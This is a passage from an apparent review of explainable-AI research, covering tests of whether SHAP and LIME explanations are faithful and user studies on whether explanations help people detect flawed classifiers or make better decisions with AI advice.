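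The 2022 and 2026 heatmap studies used methods that need access to the network's internals, so they don't show how often LIME would falsely flag a watermark, though LIME's image explanations also depend on what replaces a hidden patch.

### Interventions inside a language model

Researchers with access to a network's internals can also change an internal feature and measure the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns the numbers inside the language model into 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given text. They then trained a classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe's predictions.

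Xie and Al-Moubayed measured each feature's effect on GPT-2 itself by setting the feature to zero or increasing it, then recording the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. In the main comparison, they increased each of 116 features. The sizes of the SHAP values correlated with the sizes of the effects at only 0.26 when SHAP explained a linear probe, and 0.28 when it explained a small neural network. SHAP did not predict the direction of the effects. For the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but this agreement was a poor guide to which features affect GPT-2.

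SHAP's Shapley values were exact for the linear probe, so the low correlations don't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe. The probe can use any feature that helps it recognize a positive review, including ones that have little influence on GPT-2's next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects on GPT-2 because people who explain a probe often want to learn about the underlying language model. Their results suggest that it is unsafe to draw conclusions about the language model from an explanation of the probe, at least for one small model and one layer.

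Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, barely above chance. Yet GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77 per cent of the deletions. They suggest that a deletion may cause many small changes, each too weak to detect.

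## Do explanations help people judge a model?

An accurate explanation is of little use if people can't tell from it whether the model is good. Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME with simulated users, assuming these users recognized every word a model shouldn't rely on. They then ran three experiments with real people.

### Choosing, repairing and distrusting a classifier

In one experiment, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers chose between two classifiers that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. One was the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". The other was trained on the same posts, minus many of the words that would not help classify text from other sources.

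| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who judged by accuracy on the test posts would have chosen the wrong classifier. The workers saw six posts, with up to six words that mattered to each classifier, and most chose the right one. Of the four groups of 100 workers, the group that saw LIME's explanations of posts chosen by submodular pick did best. No group saw the posts without explanations, so we don't know how many workers would have chosen correctly without them. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing the problem.

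Mechanical Turk workers also repaired the original classifier. Ten of them each read ten explanations and marked words for deletion, and Ribeiro and colleagues trained a new classifier without each worker's words. After two more rounds with new workers, they had 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know those pages existed and spent less than four minutes on each round. But the study had no comparison group that picked words from a plain list, and many people could probably have crossed out "Posting" without LIME.

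The best-known experiment used a classifier that labelled photographs as wolves or huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

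The classifiers' flaws in these experiments were obvious once LIME's explanations revealed them, since snow has no bearing on whether an animal is a dog or a wolf. The same students answered before and after seeing the explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The wolf experiment also had no good classifier, so a student who distrusted every model would have got a perfect score. In the later study of planted shortcuts in dog photographs, heatmaps made people doubt the classifier more, but not enough to reject it.

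### Developers looking for errors

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave eleven data scientists less obvious problems to find in American census data. For example, they changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, as careless handling of missing values might. A model trained on this data predicted unusually high incomes at 38. The participants explored the data and the model with plots from one of two tools, and answered questions about six such problems. Only four noticed the problem with age, even though they were all asked how age was related to income, and the average participant found 2.5 of the six. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

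Unfaithful explanations can't be the only reason for these results, because only five participants used SHAP. The other six had a readable model, whose plots show its actual calculations.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some of them saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features seemed to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the real plots. But they rated it about as ready for deployment, and few people in either group voiced suspicion. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to deploy a model with nonsensical plots. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists. They found that curiosity drove novices to use such tools, while experts cared more about efficiency and were more cautious.

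A recent experiment on spotting errors had better results. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, recruited 42 people whose jobs involved business decisions. The participants predicted bike rentals with the help of a readable model. The model had learned from too little data and, as a result, predicted more rentals in high winds. Its predictions were off by 121 rentals on average, and the participants' by 99. When asked where the model made large errors, participants chose the right range of a feature 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by guessing. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a fixed page of questions and answers.

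Every participant saw the model's plots, so the experiment can't show how much the plots contributed. Participants had also practised on 16 cases and seen the true number of rentals, and the model did badly on half of these. Practice and knowing that few people cycle in a gale might have been enough to beat the model.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, but argue that post-hoc explanations are a poor basis for users' trust. The group, which includes Alvarez-Melis, one of SOCRAT's creators, would prefer experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. The distinction between debugging and trust is reasonable, because a developer who sees a strange explanation can examine the data, alter some inputs and retrain the model, while a doctor with a patient waiting usually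 can't.

### Predicting what a model will do

One way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 people and varied how accurate the explanations were. Participants saw a jagged line with a heatmap over it and predicted whether an AI would assign the line to class A or class B. The AI's answer depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew which stretch mattered and could make the heatmap less accurate by shifting it partly away from that stretch. Participants practiced on 20 lines with the AI's answers, then classified 20 more without seeing its answers.

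| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the heatmaps in the last two rows were almost useless. The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a misplaced heatmap is worse than none.

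Even with a perfect heatmap, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80 per cent of the predictions right, and many of the others did little better than guessing. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other.

People also have to decide how to use a list of weights. *CoAX* (2026) studied how 20 students predicted a model's output, and found that some added up the features' contributions while others used only a few features. Both strategies can fail even when the weights are correct. In the food example, the model outputs 1 for "about everything", but someone who adds the equal-weight surrogate's weights gets 0.5, and someone who looks only for "food" predicts 0.

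### Professionals deciding with AI advice

Predicting a model's output is a different task from making good decisions with its help. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. Across 7,706 participants, people who saw AI predictions with explanations did 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw only the predictions. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations did better than about 54 per cent of the people without them, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect. People who saw predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no AI support, so most of the benefit came from the predictions.

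The true effect of explanations may be smaller still. The estimated effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not significantly different from zero. Feature attributions had an estimated effect of 0.11 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but the difference between types of explanation was not significant.

Experiments with professionals have had mixed results. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found that seeing SHAP values did not significantly change people's accuracy. Apart from the data itself, they relied mainly on the model's confidence score. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent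 when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant, even though the heatmaps came last, so any benefit from practice should have increased it.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), however, found a large benefit. In a manufacturing task, domain experts who saw AI predictions with heatmaps had a median error rate one-fifth that of experts who saw only the predictions. The heatmaps may have helped by directing inspectors to spots they could check for themselves.

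Many explanations give a person no way to check the model's prediction. Suppose two patients have identical records, each listing a headache and a sneeze, but one has flu and the other a cold. If the model predicts flu for both, a perfectly faithful method gives the same explanation for both, so the doctor can't tell from it which prediction is wrong. The doctor would need information the model doesn't have, such as the result of a flu test. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues along these lines that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, because they rarely help the person verify the AI's answer.

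Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same shortfall with generative AI. Their analysis, which AI agents carried out and can update, covers 420 papers. People with AI help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI provided an explanation. Haag's effect may be smaller because Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as having a better AI. Haag's comparison of people with and without explanations is better evidence of what the explanations add.

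### When the advice is wrong

Ideally, an explanation would make people follow good advice more and bad advice less. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions significantly more often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation than when they came without one. The effect was small, and more persuasive wording didn't increase it. Following the AI more often is not in itself an improvement, because it does harm when the AI is wrong.

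Wrong AI advice can reduce accuracy more than correct advice improves it, even for experts. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 per cent when the AI's advice was correct and fell by 7 per cent when it was wrong. An explanation would be valuable here if it helped them recognize wrong advice.

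*Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), a small study, found little sign that explanations help people judge a model. Eight people rated explanations, most of them written by a GPT model, of 100 hate-speech classifications. They trusted wrong classifications 96 to 98 per cent as much as correct ones. Adding SHAP scores made explanations seem slightly more faithful, but people's ratings of faithfulness still had almost no correlation with Aziz's measure of it. However, that measure is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because it compares an explanation with the words other people had marked as evidence.

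### Satisfied users

User satisfaction is an even weaker test of faithfulness. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model's predictions, and the paper calls the survey results "a strong validation". But the cardiologists saw no deliberately unfaithful reports for comparison, and they might have liked those just as much.

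Interviews in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* suggest why. Heart specialists liked SHAP's explanations partly because they matched their clinical experience. One said that a blood marker was what they "would have guessed at first glance". Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. If people like explanations that match their expectations, a faithful explanation of a flawed model should get worse ratings than a false one that hides the flaw.

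People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 37 per cent of the people shown the least accurate heatmaps said they understood how the AI worked, though as a group they did barely better than guessing. People's ratings of their own understanding were related to their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

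Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed an experiment in which people tried to recognize deceptive texts. LIME's heatmaps improved their decisions, but so did heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Random highlighting contains no information about the model, so it may have helped by making people read more carefully.

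### People affected by the decision

Someone refused a loan usually knows less about models than a developer and can't overrule the decision as a doctor could. They may only want to know whether the model treated them fairly. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six ways of displaying explanations of biased models. Participants understood LIME's display best, with an average score of 41.2, and anchors worst, with 23.0. They most trusted a display called CP profiles, which they understood almost as badly as anchors. In general, the better people understood a display, the less they trusted it. Lower trust was a good result because the models were biased, but a company that chose its display by how much customers trusted it would probably reject the clearest ones.

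The review of medical imaging also describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise saw explanations from counterfactuals, LIME or a third method. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This doesn't show that counterfactuals would help a refused applicant find a mistake in the lender's data or get a different decision. A more direct test would put an error in each applicant's record and compare how many people find it with an explanation and with the record alone.
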